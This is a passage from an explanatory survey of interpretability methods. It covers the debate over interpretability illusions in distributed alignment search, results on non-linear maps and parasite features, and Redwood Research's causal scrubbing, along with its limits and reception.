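Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report it in GPT-2 small, again on the task with two names. Heads in layers 7 and 8 mark which name to ignore, and the copying heads, from layer 9 on, use that information. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, but patching a direction that DAS found in its activations removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. At least three quarters of the dimensions of that activation space have no influence on the MLP's output. When the group removed the part of the direction lying in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation slightly favoured the right name, with an effect of −8%.

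The corresponding removal weakened a direction that DAS found in the residual stream much less, reducing its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. The group therefore does not reject DAS but wants evidence beyond the effect on the output.

They also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL and showed that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact did not predict where editing it would work.

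### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They apply the removal test to h₃, the neuron that Makelov's group considers the true carrier. The output stays the same when h₃ rises by 2 and h₂ falls by 1, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ keeps 20% of its effect and also counts as an illusion by this test.

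The 20% figure holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled after the removal. Makelov's group patches along the line the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and this returns the output to 5. Rescaling therefore improves the result for h₃, contrary to a footnote in the reply. It also restores the full effect of v, which otherwise keeps 40%, twice as much as h₃. The removal test fails to single out v in this network with or without rescaling, which is what the reply needed to show.

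Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that inputs make activations vary in many directions, and nothing keeps this variation out of directions that don't affect later steps. They conclude that faithful representations will usually lie partly in such directions, so they regard the cases Makelov's group found as facts about how the network represents things. They compare the toy network to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov's group concedes that the roles in the toy network are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer makes v the ordinary carrier, but replies that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

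Wu's group also considers the language-model evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A 50% drop in logit difference can mean that the probability of the right name falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov's group had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the signal and that three effects of that size would together change the answer. Wu's group also objects that each factual direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so success shows only that the patch makes the model return the source's answer.

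The two groups hardly disagree about what happens in GPT-2 small. Wu's own runs gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the disputed direction in the MLP, but it would not exclude v in the toy network, where the IIA is 100%.

### Any algorithm, any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require that, and some information in networks seems to be encoded non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with arbitrary invertible maps in place of rotations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

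- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The paper describes these conditions as reasonable in practice, though it notes that some networks violate the second or third. Intuitively, every layer's activations still identify the input, so a flexible enough map can determine which inputs a swap has combined and produce an activation that gives the required output. The map itself then performs the algorithm's computation.

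The experiments used small invertible neural networks as the maps. These reached over 80% IIA on the equality task in networks with random weights, and 100% on the name task in randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task and so don't meet the fifth condition. Rotations gave more sensible results, with IIA rising roughly in step with the model's performance during training. Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that only stored the first input stayed near 50% IIA even with a non-linear map, which the authors attribute to the map's limited capacity.

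The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. A map they tested for the name task failed on names absent from its training data, though the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes and never agreed on how to make it.

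Defenders of causal abstraction recognise the problem from philosophy, where it is known that if a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping connects their states, then almost any system runs almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that lax mappings can support too many claims about what a system represents. They propose using generalisation and prediction to study which mappings are admissible. The failure on new names supports this proposal, because a mapping that only memorises should fail on unfamiliar inputs.

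An alignment can generalise to held-out examples and still be spurious. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such alignments using maps barely more flexible than rotations. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. In one deliberately absurd case, the researchers made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a model continued with "is" or "are".

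Addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, is a more worrying case. A plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a map that could also stretch and skew two dimensions after rotating gave an alignment that worked well. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result suggests that normal addition does not depend on those dimensions.

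Unlike the directions in Makelov's MLP, a parasite feature can use directions that matter elsewhere in the model, so checking for ignored dimensions would not expose it. The carry example is not evidence against standard DAS, which found no alignment there. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that parasite features can arise with pure rotations under stricter conditions.

### Finding the inputs on which an interpretation holds

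An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret even when the alignment is sound. An IIA of 78% could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or right on most inputs and wrong on the rest. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, return to the subsets of the 2021 experiment. They keep the inputs the model answers correctly, find a candidate alignment and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

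One experiment applied this method to GPT-2 small after training it to compute (a and b) or c. An activation that seemed to carry the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. In the group of inputs where the interventions worked, "a and b" was nearly always false, so the answer was simply c. The activation therefore represented c, and the alignment still lacked a variable for "a and b". Repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the algorithm and ruled out a logically equivalent one, (a or c) and (b or c).

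One experiment tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answers questions about a list of ten events by first finding the relevant event's position. Only 24% of input pairs had links. The hypothesis held mostly for the first three events and the last, and failed for those in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98%.

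The third test shows that a high IIA within a group can be uninformative. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. They conclude that the subspace they found does not represent language in general. The 2021 rule that at least one swap must change the answer excludes groups where no swap does, but one successful swap is weak evidence for a group of hundreds.

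## Causal scrubbing: Redwood Research's test of whole explanations

Many interchange interventions test one variable of an algorithm at a time. A full explanation of a network usually includes many claims about what several components compute, which ones feed into which others, and what can be ignored. In December 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, introduced a method that tests all these claims together and gives the explanation a single score. The Redwood team thought that researchers were judging explanations by improvised tests that would not scale to larger models.

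### Swap everything the hypothesis allows

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of the network's computation graph, a simpler graph that people can understand, and a map that pairs each node of the simple graph with a node of the network. Unpaired network nodes are treated as unimportant. The hypothesis implies which activations can be swapped between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once and measures how well the network still performs.

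Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, the output node combines their results with "or", and a third component, C, is unimportant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should work just as well in the run on (5, 6, 7). The same swap is not valid for B under the hypothesis, because the second number is above 3 only in (5, 6, 7). C's activation can come from any input.

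The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw an input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7), and start at the output node.
2. For each important component feeding that node, draw a random input that gives the matching node of the simple graph the same value. A might get (8, 0, 4) and B might get (1, 9, 2).
3. For the unimportant components feeding that node, draw any input at all.
4. Treat A and B in the same way, each starting from its new input, and continue until the paths reach the network's input.
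5. Run the network forward on this mixture and record its loss, the measure of error used in training.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "true" here, although no part of it received (5, 6, 7) as input. The procedure preserves the joint distribution of the values each node of the simple graph receives, and makes everything else as random as this allows.

The score compares the average loss L after scrubbing with two reference points:

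Performance recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_shuffled) / (L_network − L_shuffled)

L_network is the loss of the intact network, and L_shuffled is its loss when the labels are randomly shuffled. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means it raised the loss to L_shuffled, as if the answers were unrelated to the questions. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%.

### Why not set activations to zero?

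Researchers more commonly test whether a component matters by replacing its activation with zero or its average. The Redwood team preferred activations from other real inputs, partly because zero and the average may be values the component never produces. If its activations lie on a ring, for example, their average is in the empty middle. The Gaussian noise used in causal tracing raises a similar concern.

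Such values can also distort the measured performance. Suppose setting an irrelevant component to its average happens to raise a network's numerical predictions. The component will then look useful on data where the network guesses too high and harmful on data where it guesses too low.

Replacing an activation with a fixed value also removes variation that later parts of the network may react to. The team imagined a network that normally uses components M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2's output to zero activates M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing M2's output with its activation from another input gives the network wrong information instead, and performance drops.

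### Brackets and repeated sequences

The team first tested its explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets, and no closing bracket comes before its partner. According to the explanation, three attention heads supply the information for these checks. The team also specified how two of the heads get the overall proportion of opening brackets and whether the first bracket is opening or closing, and how the third detects a bracket without a partner by reading from right to left.

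The network kept 88% of its performance when Redwood Research tested the main claim with the details for the first two heads, 84% with the main claim and the details for the third head, and 72% with all the claims together. More specific claims allow more swaps, and the last test combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was "subtly incorrect in several ways".

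The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, they predict "B". In the simple account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "B" is marked with "A". At the second "A", a head in the second layer compares a query from that position with a key from each earlier position. The key at "B" matches, so the head copies the value from there and predicts "B". The simple hypothesis was therefore that queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and keys only on what the first layer copied from the previous token.

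This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance of a two-layer model without MLPs on web text where induction often helps. The team then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let queries and values use more of the first layer's output, and add a special rule for three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

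This is good evidence that the simple account leaves out much of what the heads do. The rise to 86% is harder to interpret, because letting information flow along more paths also means swapping less, which tends to raise the score by itself. A hypothesis that everything matters allows no meaningful swaps, so it always scores 100%.

### How it differs from causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing closely resembles the test that Geiger and colleagues developed at Stanford. Both match a simple graph to a network and patch in activations from other inputs. Redwood researchers later said they had known the Stanford work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

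In the addition network, Geiger's test replaces the sum 1 + 2 with 9 and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing intervenes only on the network, and only in ways that leave the simple graph's values unchanged, so it never tests whether a different sum would have the predicted effect. For example, it would replace the activation for 1 + 2 with the one for 2 + 1 or 0 + 3 and check that performance doesn't drop.

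This is why causal scrubbing accepts the uninformative explanation that every node carries the whole input and all of it matters. In Geiger's test, the same explanation predicts that patching any one of these nodes will make the network give its output for the other input, which is usually false.

Scrubbing is also stricter because it copies the network's graph into a tree. Suppose the input feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output D. In an ordinary patched run, B has a single activation, which C and D both receive. In the tree, each path has its own copy of B, so D can receive B's activation from one input while C receives B's activation from another. Scrubbing can therefore create mixtures that ordinary patching cannot, and reject explanations that fail only on those mixtures. But its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

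Swapping many activations at once also matters. Imagine a network that runs five identical copies of a check for whether a number is between 5 and 10, then takes a majority vote. Suppose someone wrongly hypothesizes that two copies check only the lower limit, two check only the upper limit, and one checks both, and that the network outputs "true" when at least four copies return "true". Changing one copy at a time always gives the output this hypothesis predicts, so the early version of Geiger's test, which changed one variable at a time, would accept it.

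Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis. On the inputs 1, 7 and 18, the intact network outputs "true" only for 7. After scrubbing, 1 and 18 still give "false", but 7 gives "true" in only 11 of 16 cases, because the "lower limit" copies may receive 18 and the "upper limit" copies may receive 1. The share of "true" answers falls from 33% to 23%. Later versions of Geiger's test, which change several variables together, also reject the hypothesis.

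Redwood researchers disputed parts of this comparison. They saw the tree mainly as a way to express more precise hypotheses, such as that a head matters to only one later head. They also said the restriction to swaps that leave the simple graph unchanged was not fundamental, but that nobody had yet written up the extension. They added that scrubbing specifies which interventions to run, while an accuracy measure such as IIA leaves that choice to the experimenter.

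### Errors that cancel

In 2023, researchers using Redwood's code tried causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right, and the researchers tested a separate hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order gave a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss rose as the hypothesized order differed more from the correct one.

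But the method also accepted hypotheses that were plainly false. In one case, the task was to add four numbers, the last of which was always +1 or −1 with equal probability. The program added them correctly and then added 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis claimed that the program ignored the last number, which allows scrubbing to replace that number at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
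|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | the same | 50% | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the program makes mistakes, because a swap can't improve a correct answer. Language models make many mistakes when predicting text, so the problem can arise in them as well as in toy examples.

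Redwood Research described a realistic case in which causal scrubbing can give an incomplete explanation a good score. Some attention heads in GPT-2 suppress a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. If the test data contain only cases where the rule works, those heads only make the model perform worse. An explanation that leaves them out may then score well, because the improvement from scrubbing them hides the damage from its other omissions. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

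One remedy is to compare the losses on individual inputs instead of their average, which would expose the errors of 0 and 4. The Redwood team had reservations about this because an explanation would then have to account for every random fluctuation in the network's answers, even those that don't affect its average performance. Another remedy is to use the most damaging swaps the hypothesis allows instead of random ones. In the example, always inserting +1 raises the average error to 3. Redwood Research suggested a related approach, in which an adversary tries to make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

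None of these remedies detects a hypothesis that gives the right result for a node but the wrong steps for computing it. If a program tests whether 1/a < 1/b, the hypothesis that it tests whether a > b will still pass, since the two tests always agree for positive numbers. The difference can be detected only if the hypothesis splits the node into its steps.

### What does 72% mean?

A few months after the post appeared, Buck Shlegeris, one of its eight authors, commented that he most regretted thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but when scores were much lower, he could not tell whether the explanation was mostly right with small gaps or too incomplete to be useful.

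The percentages can be misleading, as the bracket checker shows. The full hypothesis, which recovered 72%, left the network with a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave that probability would have a loss of only 0.57 and score about 87% on Redwood's scale. That score is so high because the bracket checker is extremely confident, so its loss on shuffled labels is very high. The team still considered the 72% meaningful, because scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before, and each mistake by a confident network adds a lot to the loss.

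In the same comment, Shlegeris gave the scores for the induction and bracket explanations as "numbers like 20% and 50%", lower than any in the post. He did not say where they came from. They may come from other versions of the experiments or from a different baseline. Changing the baseline can change a score greatly. The 72% result, for instance, would be negative if measured against the model that ignores the string.

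When he reviewed the work again, in December 2023 or later, Shlegeris had become more pessimistic. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and saw no simpler way to get one number for a whole explanation. But he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and doubted anyone would. Partly because of the low scores, the team had abandoned interpretability a few months after the post, and he was glad of that decision. He recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

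Others were less ready to draw that conclusion. One reply to the review pointed out that explanations of toy models for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under scrubbing. This suggests the method does not give every explanation a low score, but it leaves open whether larger models can be explained as fully.

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover in a published dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Ryan Greenblatt, another author of the scrubbing post, wanted explanations to recover about 99% of a large model's performance. He argued that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline, so an explanation that recovers 90% might cover only what weak models can do and miss the abilities that make a strong model dangerous.

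Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that anything like 99% was necessary. He expected models to consist largely of many simple rules that interact in messy ways, and thought that explaining an important part could be useful. He also argued that every ablation, including resampling, pushes a network somewhat outside its normal states. For example, two heads may normally cancel each other's errors but stop doing so when their activations come from different inputs. The test itself would then cause some of the lost performance. The Redwood side asked why the lost performance didn't simply mean that the explanation was wrong, and Nanda agreed that a different algorithm hidden in the unexplained half would be very bad.

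A mechanism missing from the explanation and an unnatural mixture of activations both lower the scrubbing score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them. Nanda suggested retraining the rest of the network around the explanation. This could help separate the two, but the retrained network might also learn to make up for a bad explanation.

### Use since then

Causal scrubbing has had more influence as an idea than as a routine test. Variengien, then working at Redwood, applied it to the proposed circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small, and Shlegeris called the results mediocre. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, a method that automatically searches for the connections a behaviour depends on. Shlegeris suspected that few people adopted scrubbing because it is tedious to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

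There is little sign of wider use in 2025 and 2026. *ScrubID*, a recent tool for auditing explanations, offers causal scrubbing as an option, but its published results use only activation patching.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) supports intervening on the parts an explanation leaves out. The paper tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, along with deliberately broken versions of those explanations that a good measure should reject. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid from invalid explanations, and only when they also intervened on variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The group's own measure passed every test and could give a stable result after as few as 30 sampled interventions.
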